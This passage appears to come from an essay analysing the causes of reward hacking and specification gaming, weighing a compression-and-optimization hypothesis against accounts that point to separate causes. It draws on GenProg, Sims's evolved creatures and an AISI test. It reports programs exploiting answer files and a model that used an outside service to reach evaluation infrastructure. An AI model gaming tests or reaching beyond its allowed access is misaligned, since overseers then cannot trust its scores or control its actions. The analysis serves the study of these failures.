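Wang and colleagues would attribute all these cases to a common cause. Their hypothesis combines compression with strong optimization and the adaptation of policies and evaluators to each other. Their account is about large models, and it is strongest there, since it explains why human ratings, ratings by other models and automatic checks all fail. Compression and strong optimization also describe the falling creatures well. But GenProg's tests didn't adapt to its programs, and Sims's swimmers benefited from errors in the simulator's arithmetic rather than from compression. Those errors would have distorted even a score that included everything Sims cared about.

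*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues for separate causes. A model can learn to cheat even when every label in its training is correct. The essay also mentions a speculation that sound training taught models to be persistent, and that persistence turned into cheating when a task was too hard. On this account, a faulty test explains why cheating scores well but not why a particular model cheats. That is a fair criticism of any theory that explains cheating only by the score it earns. The criticism is weaker for evolved creatures, since a behaviour spreads among them almost entirely because it scores well.

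The repair test groups cases by what has to be fixed, regardless of how they arose. This is the most useful approach for an engineer with a broken evaluation, because the same measure, such as keeping the answers on a separate machine, protects against both a random mutation and a scheming agent. But how an exploit arises affects how long a repair lasts. Once the answer files were out of reach, GenProg's programs could not search for them. The model in AISI's unsolvable test wrote code on an outside service to get at the evaluation infrastructure, so its evaluators also have to anticipate what it will try next.
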